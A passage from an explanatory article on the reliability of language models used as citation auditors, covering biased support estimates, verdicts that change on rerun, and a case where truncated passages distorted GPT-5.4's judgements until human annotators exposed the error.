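GPT-OSS-120B accepts very few bad citations but rejects nearly half of the good ones. A publisher that sends every rejected citation to an editor might tolerate that. But neither auditor would reliably estimate the share of a chatbot's citations that are supported. The correct figure is 18%, while GPT-OSS-120B would put it at about 12% and the other auditor at about 26%.

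The direction of the bias can also change with the material. Peng and colleagues found GPT-5.4 too strict on coding transcripts, where it treated optional steps as requirements, and too lenient on research reports, where it accepted partial matches. A correction based on one kind of record could therefore make the results worse on another.

### Asking the same question again

An auditor can also give different verdicts when it checks the same claims twice. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two systems that answer questions about a set of research papers. The first retrieved passages from the papers, and the second browsed a wiki that a model had written from them. GPT-5.4 judged whether the cited text supported each claim, using four labels. When Cochran sent GPT-5.4 the same requests again, 19 of 132 verdicts (14%) changed for the first system and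 24 of 241 (10%) changed for the second.

The overall rates moved by no more than about four percentage points, because many of the changes cancelled out. An overall rate can therefore look stable while a noticeable share of the individual verdicts change, which matters if each verdict decides what happens to a particular person or document. Repeating the question and taking the majority verdict helps, but Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes brought most of the available improvement.

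Rerunning also gives a baseline for judging other changes. Cochran's script had kept only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage, which shortened nearly all of the first system's passages and none of the wiki system's. With the full passages, 57 of the first system's 132 verdicts changed, three times as many as in the plain rerun. The share of its citations that GPT-5.4 judged supported rose from 19% to 54%. The wiki system, which had seemed clearly better at 40%, was now behind at 42%.

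Cochran discovered the mistake by having two annotators label 100 of the claims. They agreed with each other on 94. Before the correction, the auditor agreed with one annotator on 54 claims and with the other on 50. After it, those numbers rose to 69 and 65. Cochran had set a minimum of 70% agreement in advance, so even the corrected auditor failed against both annotators. In all the remaining disagreements, the annotators judged the claim supported and the auditor did not.
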